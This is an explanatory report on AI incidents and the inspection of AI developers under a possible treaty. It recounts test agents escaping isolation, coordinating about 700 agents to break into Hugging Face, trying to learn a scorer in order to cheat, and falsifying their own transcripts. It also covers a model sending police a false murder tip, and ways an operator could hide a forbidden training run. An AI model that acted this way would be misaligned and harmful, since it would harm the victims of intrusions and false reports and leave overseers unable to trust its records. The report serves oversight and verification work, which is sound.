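The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards and got out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached parts of the company's production systems and downloaded private data, including four code repositories.

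Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, so agents looked for ways to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked, but OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
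|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
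| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 29 July | The outside researchers start work |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the outside researchers publish theirs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says the managers who handled incidents did not understand in early July that agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

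On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. The two companies saw the connection when they compared their records.

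### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. Their agreement with OpenAI allowed them two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

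The outside investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. Each transcript contains an agent's written reasoning, the commands it gave and the results it received. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

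The investigators did not know how much of the attack this selection covered. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records that would let them check. OpenAI said that assembling it would take too long and chose to continue with the existing selection. During the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could match only three of those 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

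For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple search similar to one the investigators had outlined. The combined set of about 1,300 transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the message board activity between 7 and 13 July. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts. They would have missed this, one of their most important findings, if the work had ended after the planned two days.

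The outside investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, the start date that Fortune (2026) gives. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the message boards of May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards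 and its plans for fixing them.

The limits left at least one gap in the evidence. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI told them that switching to a new server that day had erased the earlier messages. Yet OpenAI's report states that the company preserved the old server's storage. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and a copy of the old data survived. An inspector with a right to the records could have asked for that copy.

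Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the terms of their access. OpenAI let them publish 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to Wijk and colleagues, they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

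METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data while making one chart, and its account of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators caught these errors and expected that there were others. They found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

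Some questions about the attack also remained open. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but did not know what, so they could not say whether the agents' plans to cheat would have worked.

### Logs that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. In one, an agent ran a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. By 11 July, agents could make a transcript show one command while their computer ran another. They shared the technique on the message board, where other agents found and tried it.

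The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. The motive makes little practical difference to an inspector, because a false entry is just as misleading whoever it was meant for.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Preparing a falsification left visible traces earlier in the transcript, and the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning. These are good reasons to think most of the record was accurate. But a more careful falsification would be harder to find, and the automated search missed at least one case the investigators knew about.

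The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained much wider control of OpenAI's systems, including the cluster of machines that hosted the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. A chain of custody would not have helped, because it protects evidence only after an investigator collects it.

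In one check, the investigators took another 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more. This is strong evidence that few relevant agents were missing from the data. It is weaker evidence that the entries were true, since both sets of records came from OpenAI's systems and agents had tried to tamper with both.

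Records held by other companies offer a more independent check. Hugging Face had its own evidence of which credentials the intruders used and what they reached, and this evidence had already helped identify OpenAI as the source. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, which agrees with the transcripts. The agents had used a customer's machine at Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name. Both companies might have records of connections and file transfers.

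The agents had gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, so an inspector could not assume that the company's logs were intact. Records held outside OpenAI also show very little about what an agent did inside it, or why. OpenAI (2026) says it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events on both companies' networks. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers, so other governments would have no particular reason to treat its conclusions as neutral.

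An international inspectorate would need access to records from companies other than the one it was inspecting, including some in other countries. It would also want the developer to have kept a copy of its logs where agents could not alter them.

### Two or three months before anyone was told

Hugging Face itself detected the attack and learned who was behind it nine days after it began. Others affected by AI agents waited much longer. The Australian government was told on 10 September of an intrusion into its Medicare portal 84 days earlier, on 18 June. In September, Google confirmed intrusions that had taken place in May.

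A less serious case in Philadelphia shows how long discovery and notification can take. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, had instructions to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The police spam filter caught it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan American website, the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

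Of those 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. A rule requiring companies to inform victims within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay only to 73 days. Faster inspectors would not have helped, because the deadlines in the chemical weapons and test ban treaties start only after a government has become suspicious. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence in Philadelphia would have been gone for six weeks before anyone looked for it.

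In October, after Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected and deal with the problems. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, quotes a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a new US office that oversees AI. The office said the company had told it the activity was over, but did not mention checking this itself.

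Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents without the developer's help. The Insider reports that Transluce, an outside AI laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents probably linked to OpenAI. Such detection could give an inspectorate an early reason to ask questions, but the inspectorate would still need the developer's records to find out whose agents they were and what else they had done.

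### What an invitation is worth

OpenAI let the outside investigators in nine days after it linked its agents to the attack, and they published their findings four weeks later. The OPCW's report on Douma took almost 11 months. OpenAI's offices were safer and easier to reach than Douma, but governments would still have needed time to agree on an inspection, and the accused company or country might have contested it.

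The investigators also saw material that a company would normally guard closely, including the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model. OpenAI staff made time for them during an emergency. When the investigators objected to gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually filled most of the gaps. A company under compulsory inspection might have had its lawyers answer the questions and handed over only what the rules required.

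The investigation changed what the public knew. In late July, Fortune (2026) still described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was probably a more important motive, and they published the extent of the falsified records. They consider the investigation an excellent precedent, and it probably was one for learning quickly from an accident.

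This kind of investigation would be a poor way to verify a treaty, because the company under investigation, OpenAI, decided whether to admit outside investigators, whom to admit, which period they could examine and what they could publish. OpenAI used these powers fairly generously, but another company could refuse to admit anyone, or invite investigators it expected to be lenient.

Depending on future invitations can influence even investigators who try to be independent. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests they are wrong. Still, a government that suspected OpenAI of violating a treaty would have good reason to ask what a less accommodating report might have contained. The Committee for the Prevention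 of Torture also depends on cooperation, but it does not lose its right to visit a country by publishing criticism.

Inspectors would also ask different questions under a treaty that required developers to keep dangerous models under control. They would mainly ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The warnings in May and June and the agents' spread through OpenAI's own systems after the attack would be important evidence. The investigators' terms excluded most of this. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, China could complain through the AI incident channel that it and the United States announced in September, but it would have no right to see OpenAI's records.

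Two later METR reviews at Anthropic show how much the terms can vary, though neither was about an incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The reviewers expected later reviews to have different terms.

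Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

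That concern is reasonable, and chemical companies had a similar one. But the chemical weapons treaty protects only details unrelated to the accusation, whereas Anthropic withheld evidence that METR's conclusions depended on. Readers who trust METR may find its conclusions persuasive anyway, but a government deciding whether a rival had broken a treaty would need someone it trusted to see the evidence and be free to report what it showed.

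## Inspecting an AI developer or data centre without taking its secrets

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs larger than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in one draft treaty. One government accuses another of hosting such a run at a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The accused government agrees that the chips were busy that week but says they were doing permitted work, such as answering customers' queries and training smaller models. Inspectors have to find out whether that is true, and the operator doesn't want them to take its model weights, code or training data.

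*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, divides this kind of inquiry into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared work happened as described, and that nothing else ran, either at known data centres or on hidden chips. The second task is harder, because one good piece of evidence can prove that a forbidden run took place, but ruling it out requires an account of nearly everything the chips did.

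### A training run shorter than the journey

A run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the chips' combined speed. If each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, ten thousand chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish the run in 250,000 seconds.

| Number of chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days |
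| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Under the chemical weapons treaty, up to five days can pass between when the host is warned and when inspectors enter an undeclared site. If a run on 10,000 chips began when the warning arrived, it would finish about two days before the inspectors got in. In practice, the accuser would also need time to notice the run and make its case. Faster travel would help very little at the largest sites, where a run could start and finish within a working day.

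A run of this size might produce a model with about 100 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they fill 200 gigabytes. That file would fit on a memory stick, and a connection carrying ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in under three minutes. If the operator encrypts the stored weights, it can make them unreadable even faster by destroying a short key.

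Copying model weights also leaves the original in place. Inspectors can detect that uranium has been removed from a store by measuring what remains, but finding the weights in a data centre does not show that no copy has been sent abroad.

### Records to keep before anyone is accused

Inspectors who arrive late could still find some evidence. They can count chips a month later if cameras have shown that none left the building. The electricity company has billing records, and staff remember at least some of what they did. But logs, traffic measurements and intermediate copies of the weights survive only if someone has arranged to keep them. A treaty would therefore have to require operators of large data centres to keep these records whether or not anyone suspected them of a violation.

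The operator would need to record continuously which job each group of chips was running, how much power and network capacity the job used, and which chips entered or left the site. During training, it would also have to save copies of the weights, called snapshots, at regular intervals. Inspectors could repeat the steps between two snapshots only if the operator had also kept the code, the training data in the order used, and the random numbers the program drew.

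Storing regular snapshots of a training run would be a manageable burden. A snapshot from which training can resume takes up several times as much space as the finished weights, perhaps 1.5 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Hourly snapshots of a 2.9-day run would fill about 100 terabytes, which is not much for a data centre with 10,000 AI chips.

The snapshots could stay on the operator's premises while the inspectorate held only their fingerprints. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string. The fingerprints of all 70 snapshots would take up about two kilobytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which software built into the chips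 would save the snapshots, compute their fingerprints, and either store the fingerprints or send them to a server that the inspectors trust.

The fingerprints should leave the site as soon as the chips produce them. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in July 2026, and a government hiding a violation would have a stronger motive to alter records. Once the inspectorate has a fingerprint, the operator cannot replace the file without being caught. But if the operator entered false information originally, the fingerprint only proves that the entry has not changed.

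Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip in Philadelphia, so a year seems a sensible minimum retention period, at least for fingerprints and summary logs, which are small.

An operator could still delete the snapshots and blame a technical fault. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. If the same rule applied to missing records, a guilty operator would gain less by deleting them, because inspectors could report the gap without proving what it concealed. But disks can fail, so the treaty would also need to require a second copy of the records.

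### What each kind of evidence would give away

Each record that helps inspectors also tells them something about the operator's business. The protections below adapt managed access to computers and files.

| Evidence | Secret it could expose | Possible protection | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | The site's capacity and layout | Inspectors choose racks at random, and the host covers other equipment | Usable now |
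| Power and cooling records | How busy the site is, and when a large model is in training | A sealed meter reports only daily totals | Usable now for rough checks |
| Job logs | Customers' names and research plans | Codes replace names, and inspectors examine a sample in full on site | Usable now where the operator cooperates |
| Staff interviews | Anything an employee knows | Both sides agree the topics, but no manager attends | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
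| Network traffic | Code, data and possibly weights | A sealed device reports only whether the traffic fits the declared job | Needs development |
| Saved weights | The model itself | The files stay on site, and the inspectorate holds fingerprints | Fingerprints work now, but proof of how the weights arose needs development |
| Re-run of part of the training | Weights, code and data together | A sealed cluster reports a match or a mismatch, and both sides watch its memory being wiped | Needs development |

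### Checks that could start now

Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California. The chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. With 500 chips, the run in the example would take 58 days, so inspectors could dismiss an accusation that the site did it in a single week. With 10,000 chips, the count would prove only that the run was possible.

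Serial numbers are more useful for finding chips kept elsewhere. If a manufacturer delivered 12,000 chips to a site where inspectors find 10,000, the operator has to explain the difference. Ansari rates an international chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One reason is that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites can train one model together.

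Servers at known places could also help verify a chip's location by sending it coded challenges and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals only a general location, which keeps the site's exact address secret. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the challenges from another place.

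Power records show whether the chips were working hard. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts and the run uses almost 1,000 megawatt-hours. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, so inspectors can compare the cooling records with the electricity bills. Inspectors could quickly clear an idle site, but the accused operator in this example admits that its chips were busy. Ansari notes that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

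Job logs can narrow the possibilities further. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. Software can also sort jobs by their patterns of activity, and in one set of tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari thinks both methods could be deployed now, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their jobs. The billing records cover only one company at a time, and a government running its own machines has none.

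With complete logs, inspectors could do what researchers call compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours the operator can explain and checking whether enough unexplained ones remain for a forbidden run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the example run needs about 694,000 of them, or 9.6%. Inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of the month's chip-hours to rule it out. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use less than 1%, so they would have to verify more than 99%.

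That standard is very hard to meet, because an operator could exaggerate how long its permitted jobs took and use the surplus for the hidden run. If it claimed a million chip-hours for work that efficient code could finish in 900,000, it would gain 100,000. Seven such exaggerations would free 700,000 chip-hours, enough for the whole run. To catch this, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

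Interviews require no new technology. A large training run involves engineers, data specialists and people who keep the machines working, and inspectors can question them separately and compare their answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In Iraq, officials resisted UNMOVIC interviews without minders, which suggests that the right to speak to staff alone matters more than the number of interviews.

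### Testing the operator's explanation

The more powerful methods examine the computation itself. A network tap, for example, intercepts the data passing between chips. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and a device could compare this traffic with the declared job. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. The device would have access to some of the operator's most sensitive data, so both sides would have to inspect its design before either could accept it.

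Scher and Thiergart also propose a method that reveals much less. Operators would divide their chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the data needed to train a model efficiently across groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. The drawback is that nobody could efficiently train large models at such a site, even permitted ones.

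Ansari doubts that limits on connections will remain useful for long. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet speeds. The largest is a tenth the size of the model in the example, but the techniques are improving quickly. Slow connections would probably make a hidden run less efficient, but not impossible.

Inspectors can test an operator's innocent explanation by having part of the training re-run. Suppose the operator says its chips were training several small models during the suspicious week. Inspectors randomly choose a stretch of that training between two snapshots. The operator loads the first snapshot, the code and the data onto a sealed cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints recorded earlier. The cluster then repeats the training and reports whether the result matches the second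 snapshot, without showing the inspectors the weights.

How much work inspectors need to repeat depends on how much of the declared work is false. Suppose the month's declared work at the 10,000-chip site is divided into 100 equal blocks, and ten of them were invented to hide the forbidden run. Inspectors who test 20 blocks at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false block. Repeating all 20 in full would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips 60 days. Repeating a randomly chosen hundredth of each would take about 14 hours, and could be enough if the whole block is fictitious. At the 100,000-chip site, hiding the same run would take only one false block in 100, and the chance of picking it would fall to 20%.

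A careful cheat could avoid inventing whole blocks by running genuine permitted jobs on 90% of its chips, claiming they had used all of them, and putting the hidden run on the rest. Every re-run would then match. To detect this, inspectors would have to combine re-runs with power measurements and a reliable estimate of how many chips each job needed. They would also have to allow for small rounding differences between runs on different machines, and a cheat might try to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, which is how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

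Snapshots could also expose a training run that had been split in two. An operator might stop just below 10²⁴ FLOP, declare the run finished, and later continue from the same weights under another name. If the first snapshot of the second run has the same fingerprint as the last snapshot of the first, the second run is a continuation of the first. Altering a few weights in between would change the fingerprint, but the operator would then have to explain where the second run's starting weights came from.

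This approach still lacks a cluster that both governments trust. The accused government would fear that the cluster could copy its model, and the accuser would fear that the host had programmed it to always report a match. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues recommend building small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Ansari classes the approach as "requires R&D", meaning that it seems technically possible but has no working prototype.

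Counters on the chips would be simpler for inspectors to use, since each chip could report how many operations it had done. The H100 already has such counters, but their makers designed them for finding faults, and an operator can interfere with them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. A separate tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might be ready sooner. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed it among ideas without working prototypes.

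Much of this research also assumes a larger violation than the one in the example. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand chips running for two months would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the example's limit of 10²⁴. To verify that lower limit, inspectors would have to monitor smaller sites and notice much shorter gaps in the records.

### The European Commission's power to examine a model

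Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the legal right to evaluate general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The Commission can do this to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough to tell. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. No government has to accuse another, which removes one of the obstacles that have prevented challenge inspections.

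The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Its request must state the reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets. The Commission could begin using these powers only on 2 August 2026, so it has had very little time to do so.

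Even full use of Article 92 would not settle the accusation in the example. Experts who test a finished model can learn what it can do, but not how much computation was used to train it, because a more efficient developer can reach the same ability with less. The article provides for access to a model, not for a search of the data centre where it was trained. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a government's secret programme could fall outside it.

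The Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report this figure and has no independent technical means of checking it. The Commission could ask for logs and calculations, but it would have the same reason as a treaty inspector to doubt their accuracy.

### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

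Resident inspectors would avoid the timing problem because they would already be on site when a run began. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to the companies because a bank cannot choose its regulator.

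Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

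The exclusions matter if this is to be a model for a treaty. METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. A common way to estimate the size of a training run is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. Without knowing the architecture, evaluators may be unable to do this calculation and would have to work from chip-hours instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A treaty inspector checking the size of a run would need to report on those subjects.

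Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

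OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the task, they can see snapshots of models in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards.

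These terms are narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and chooses which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

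One of Apollo's conditions would cause particular difficulty in a treaty inspection. Its team cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it would also let an organisation that had broken a treaty keep a witness's account out of a report whenever the inspectors had no documents to support it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

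Both programmes are still useful for learning how long outsiders need to understand a company's systems, which secrets they have to see, and how often the two sides disagree about redactions. But the companies volunteered and chose their evaluators, so the programmes don't test whether resident inspectors would catch a hidden run. Even a resident team with complete access would see only the sites and systems it knew about.

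### The fear that inspection helps rivals

Companies and governments object that an inspectorate would become a route for espionage. An inspector who has seen how the best developer trains its models could later work for a competitor or pass the knowledge to a government. The developer could lose profits. Inspections meant to slow a dangerous race might also speed it up if leaked details helped other developers move faster, as Anthropic feared when it redacted METR's report.

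Inspection equipment also creates risks. A tap on a data centre's network gives thieves another place to steal model weights, and a sensor made abroad could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. Sealed areas inside ordinary processors also have a poor security record. Ansari lists several attacks that broke into one made by Intel, and reports that the protection available on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips.

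Inspectors can often work with very little information, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. To establish the size of a training run, they need to know how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed, but not which ideas made the model better. Daily power totals and coded job logs would be of limited use to a competitor. They might help an intelligence agency estimate a country's computing capacity, but satellite images of power lines and cooling equipment already allow a rough estimate.

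Another reply is that the inspectors and the host do not have to trust each other if both can examine the equipment. They could agree on an open design, choose the device they will use at random from a batch, and dismantle the others to look for alterations. Ansari argues that such equipment does not have to be secure against every break-in, provided that a break-in leaves traces, as with the IAEA's seals. This standard is reasonable for a device that counts operations, but less reassuring for one that handles model weights, because detecting that someone has copied the weights does not make them secret again.

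Rules about the inspectors themselves can reduce the remaining risk. An inspectorate could exclude nationals of the accusing country, as the chemical weapons treaty does, and bar inspectors from working for AI companies for some time after they leave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its assessors. A long ban would make it hard for a small inspectorate to recruit, though, because AI companies most want to hire the people who can recognise a disguised training run.

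The objection is therefore weak against chip counts, power totals and summary logs, and much stronger against network taps and re-runs with today's equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But that access shows inspectors more of what the operator wants to hide. In the example, a government that wanted to clear its name this year could open the data centre, hand over power records and logs, and let its engineers speak in private. If the chips had been busy all week and nobody had recorded fingerprints in advance, the inspectors might still be unable to tell whether the forbidden run had happened.

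## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate and the response to them

No international body has the right to enter an AI company or a data centre. Researchers have drafted designs for such a body, and the most detailed specifies voting rules and how many hours' notice an inspection requires. Governments discussed AI oversight a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but the texts they signed gave nobody a right to inspect.

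### The International Superintelligence Agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to make it safe. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The draft was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

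The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days or ask for more time, the run could go ahead. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

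The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Ten thousand chips could do that much computing in about seven hours, so inspectors who set out after an alarm would almost always arrive too late. The draft therefore relies mainly on monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility monitored by the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a violator would need a much larger hidden cluster.

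Challenge inspections are meant to find such clusters. Under Article X of the draft, any member can request one. The agency's own analysts can also bring a case to its Executive Council, so an inspection need not begin with one government accusing another. Article III gives the council 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, and eight votes approve an inspection. This "green light" rule has a slightly lower threshold than the nuclear test ban treaty, which requires 30 votes out of 51. Neither article stops the accuser or the accused from voting.

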